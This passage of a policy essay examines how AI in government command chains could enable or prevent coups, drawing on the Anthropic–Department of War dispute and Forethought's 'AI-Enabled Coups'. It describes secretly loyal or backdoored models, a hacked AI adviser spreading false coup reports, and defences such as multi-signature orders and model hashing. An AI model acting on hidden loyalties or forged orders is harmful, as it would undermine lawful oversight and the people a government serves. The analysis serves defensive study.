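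By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's suppliers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. A federal appeals court wrote in April that the department had used Claude "in connection with various military operations", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The military confirmed using AI tools in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Humans could make the final decisions even if AI drafted the orders and passed them on, so the statement doesn't show whether AI did either. No head of state is publicly known to use AI to carry orders to the armed forces.

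### What a supplier may forbid

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth told the company that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

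The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An instruction from the top can therefore change which model much of a government uses within days. An official who could fake such an instruction, or who ran the systems himself, could change which model carries a leader's orders just as quickly.

Anthropic had much less control after delivery. The US District Court found that its usage policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not see what the department typed, nor could it alter or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic could not read them. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, had warned that the company might disable the model during a military operation, but the government later backed away from this argument.

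Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If he was right, a leader whose outside communications had been cut could not have asked for an exception. The court found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

The courts disagreed about whether the government could exclude Anthropic. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as not requiring hostile intent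 by the supplier. The majority accepted that the Department of War could reasonably fear that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

The evidence for that fear included Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency. According to the district court, that agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court also held that a model's training could constrain military operations even if the supplier had no access after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on the company's theoretical ability to send updates. The district court's record suggests such updates would be slow, because a new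 Claude model must pass the department's own tests and completely replace the old one.

The department has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

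A supplier like Anthropic therefore has most of its influence before delivery, when it trains the model. After delivery, the government's administrators hold the five powers in the table, and a contract clause would not stop an administrator who had decided to overthrow the president.

### Loyal systems, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. It concerns systems that surpass the best human experts at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, which it describes as far beyond the AI of the time. The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse unlawful orders. AI that replaces these people could remove that limit on what a ruler or plotter can do.

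Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three sources of danger. An AI workforce could be openly loyal to one person, some systems could have secret loyalties, and a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable models. They write mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The next three paragraphs extend their argument to a protective agency, which goes beyond their text.

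A leader might replace the technicians at his communications agency with AI that obeyed only him. This would make a palace coup harder, because plotters would have no operators to recruit. But the system would recognise him by an account or a key and would obey anyone who took it from him, whereas a bodyguard of ten years could see that the man giving orders was not the president. If the system instead obeyed the agency's director, the director could cut off the leader's communications without having to persuade any operators.

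Secret loyalties are harder to detect. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company tells his AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on. Researchers have already built models whose aims stay hidden until a chosen moment, although Forethought judged in 2025 that nobody could easily build this into a prominent system without colleagues noticing. A model secretly loyal to the director of a leader's protective agency could run the leader's network faithfully for years, then delay the order dismissing the director and warn him. An agency that buys its model is more likely to be the victim of a secret loyalty than to have created one. Its director could get much the same result by giving the model a standing instruction, which takes far less skill, but an auditor could read it.

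If the guards had better AI than everyone else, they could break into ministers' phones, work out which generals were wavering, and produce forgeries that no other agency could detect. A mild form of unequal access to AI already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme for using its new Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity, and the US District Court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Secrecy would make the problem worse in a protective agency, because few outsiders would know what its systems could do.

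One scenario in Forethought's text closely resembles Singh's theory. Plotters hack into an AI adviser that most military officers rely on, and it tells all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Each officer receives this message privately, so it does not create common knowledge as a broadcast does. But an officer who knows that his colleagues use the same adviser can guess that they have received it too. The plotters would be "making a fact", in Singh's phrase, without a television station. This would work less well if officers telephoned one another, or if the leader could still appear on television.

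### Resistance, rivals and unreliable models

Institutions may not easily hand over their chains of command to AI. Armies are cautious about new equipment, and the American military says that people still make the final decisions. Forethought expects this caution but thinks that competition or a war could overcome it. The Anthropic dispute is weak evidence for both possibilities. Agencies dropped a widely praised model within days, which suggests that they did not yet depend on it completely. But they dropped it because the president told them to, and similar obedience could help a leader who wanted AI that obeyed only him.

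Using AI from several companies is a stronger obstacle. If the army, the interior ministry and the president's guards use models from different companies, no single administrator can mislead all three forces. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers for this reason, but warns that those suppliers may have used one company's AI to build their systems, in which case the same hidden loyalty could appear in all of them. The leader's own channel is more vulnerable than the army as a whole, because one agency may run it with one model.

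Models may also be too unreliable for the job. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas described Claude as "still unpredictable" at a hearing in May 2026. The US District Court notes that models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little or no human supervision. Plotters would have to worry about this as much as a leader would, because an agent told to hold back the president's orders might let one through or disable a system the plotters needed.

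This objection is a good reason to expect a careful government to keep people in the chain for now. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of a careless or frightened government. Developers are also working to make their models more dependable. A disloyal administrator could even benefit from an unreliable model by blaming a missing order on a malfunction, as the operators at Mukhalatka blamed a breakdown in 1991.

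### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) explains that these agents would have legal duties without the full rights of legal persons. *Law-Following AI* argues that government AI agents without this design may be much more willing to follow unlawful orders.

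A Lawfare article calls such agents "AI henchmen". It uses a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a special forces team to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could also fear punishment. An AI henchman would have no innate fear of punishment and might be more competent.

LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives reasons for basing AI's constraints on law rather than morality. Laws come from a small set of recognised sources, their prohibitions tend to be clearer, and there are established procedures for settling disputes about what they mean. An order to kill a rival is an easy case under this approach, but palace coups are often harder because plotters try to make each step look lawful.

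Suppose an administrator tells an AI system that follows the law to delete the president's account because his ID has leaked. Two courts in Seoul reached opposite verdicts on a similar deletion, and the system would have only seconds to decide. It might do better to refuse any step that would cut off the president, even one that appears lawful, until someone outside the agency confirms it.

A government may not want to buy a system designed to follow the law. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, as written, does not require a model to carry out unlawful orders, but his department objected to any supplier having a veto, and the appeals court allowed it to treat a possible refusal as a security risk. The refusals in that case came from a company's restrictions and a commercial model's safeguards, not from a law-following system. But the department's worry that a model might stop cooperating in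 the middle of an operation would apply to a law-following system too. The main question is whether occasional wrong refusals would do more harm than obeying the rare order that helps to overthrow a government.

### Who decides when the leader is silent

Some disputes over what is lawful are about who holds office. In Russia in 1993, an AI system that followed the Constitutional Court instead of Yeltsin might have refused to help disconnect the parliament's telephones. But Yeltsin controlled FAPSI, the government communications agency, so he could have had the system replaced with a more obedient one. Law-following AI restrains a leader or a plotter only if he cannot choose which model is used.

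When a leader is cut off, the system also has to determine why the leader is silent. Suppose the law lets a vice president take over when the president cannot do his job. The system has heard nothing from the president for a day, and the vice president reports that the president is ill. If that is true, the vice president's orders are lawful. But plotters may have cut the president's lines, and the silence this caused would seem to support the vice president's claim.

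Any automatic rule for responding to such a silence gives someone an advantage. If authority passes to the deputy after 24 hours, plotters can trigger the transfer by disconnecting the president and waiting. Freezing all orders stops forgeries but also keeps loyal units from moving. Keeping units in place suited the king in Spain but would have been disastrous for Lenin in 1918. Following the president's last verified orders is probably safer for a few hours, but those orders soon go out of date.

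Forethought considers three ways for AI to handle unclear rules in general. The system could follow what the people who wrote the rules intended, but they might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text. It could predict how a court or committee would rule, but a committee that AI always obeyed could stage a coup itself. It could also judge the text on its own, but a clever plotter might find a loophole. Forethought does not choose among these and recommends testing systems beforehand on a very large number of strange cases. Those cases should include one in which the president is silent and a deputy has a plausible story.

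### How many keys an order should need

A government can also require several people to approve an order, rather than relying on the leader or his deputy alone. Forethought suggests this for orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes and possibly a veto for a court. The same rule could protect ordinary orders. Each approver would sign orders digitally with a private key, and the system would carry out an order only if enough of them had signed it.

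Suppose there are *n* keys and an order needs *m* of them. Plotters must control *m* keys to forge an order. To block a genuine order, they must withhold *n* − *m* + 1 keys, which leaves only *m* − 1.

With five keys, requiring four makes orders hard to forge but lets any two holders block the leader. If only two are required, any two holders can forge an order, but it takes four to block one. The last two columns below use an assumed probability of 0.1 that each holder turns disloyal, independently of the others.

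| Signatures required (of 5) | Disloyal holders needed to forge | Disloyal holders needed to block | Chance plotters can forge | Chance plotters can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

The number of key holders plotters need to forge an order and the number they need to block one always add up to one more than the number of keys, which makes six here. A government can make both harder only by adding keys. With seven keys and four required, plotters need four holders for either purpose, and each risk falls from 0.0086 to 0.0027. But the government then has to find seven trustworthy people and reach four of them in the middle of the night, when a coup may be over in hours.

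Which mistake is worse depends on the order. A high threshold for moving troops would have hindered Tejero and Milans, who needed troops to leave their barracks, but it would also have hindered Chávez, who needed soldiers to move in 2002. A government could require four signatures to attack a building in the capital and only two to call troops back. Giving a court a veto over attacks would make forgery even harder, but the court could then block the leader on its own.

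If the leader holds one of the five keys and an order requires three signatures, his captors need only two of the other four holders to forge an order or block one. The chance that at least two of those four are disloyal is 0.052, about six times the 0.0086 in the table. The risk is even higher if the holders tend to change sides together, as officials in a coup often do. Giving keys to a judge, an opposition leader and a general therefore protects a leader better than keeping all five inside his own guard service.

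Forethought also proposes giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. A similar switch on a leader's command system would let people stop an AI agent that had begun acting on forged orders. But anyone who could use the switch alone could also stop the leader's real orders from getting through, so it should take more than one person to use it.

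None of this works if the administrator can change the software that counts the signatures, because he could then forge an order without any keys. A separate, simple program that the AI cannot edit should therefore count them. Forethought recommends computing a hash of a model after training, as a digital fingerprint, and storing copies of the hash in several safe places. Anyone with a copy could then check whether someone had altered or swapped the model. The same method would work for the program that counts the signatures, as long as at least one of the people who check it does not owe his job to the administrator.
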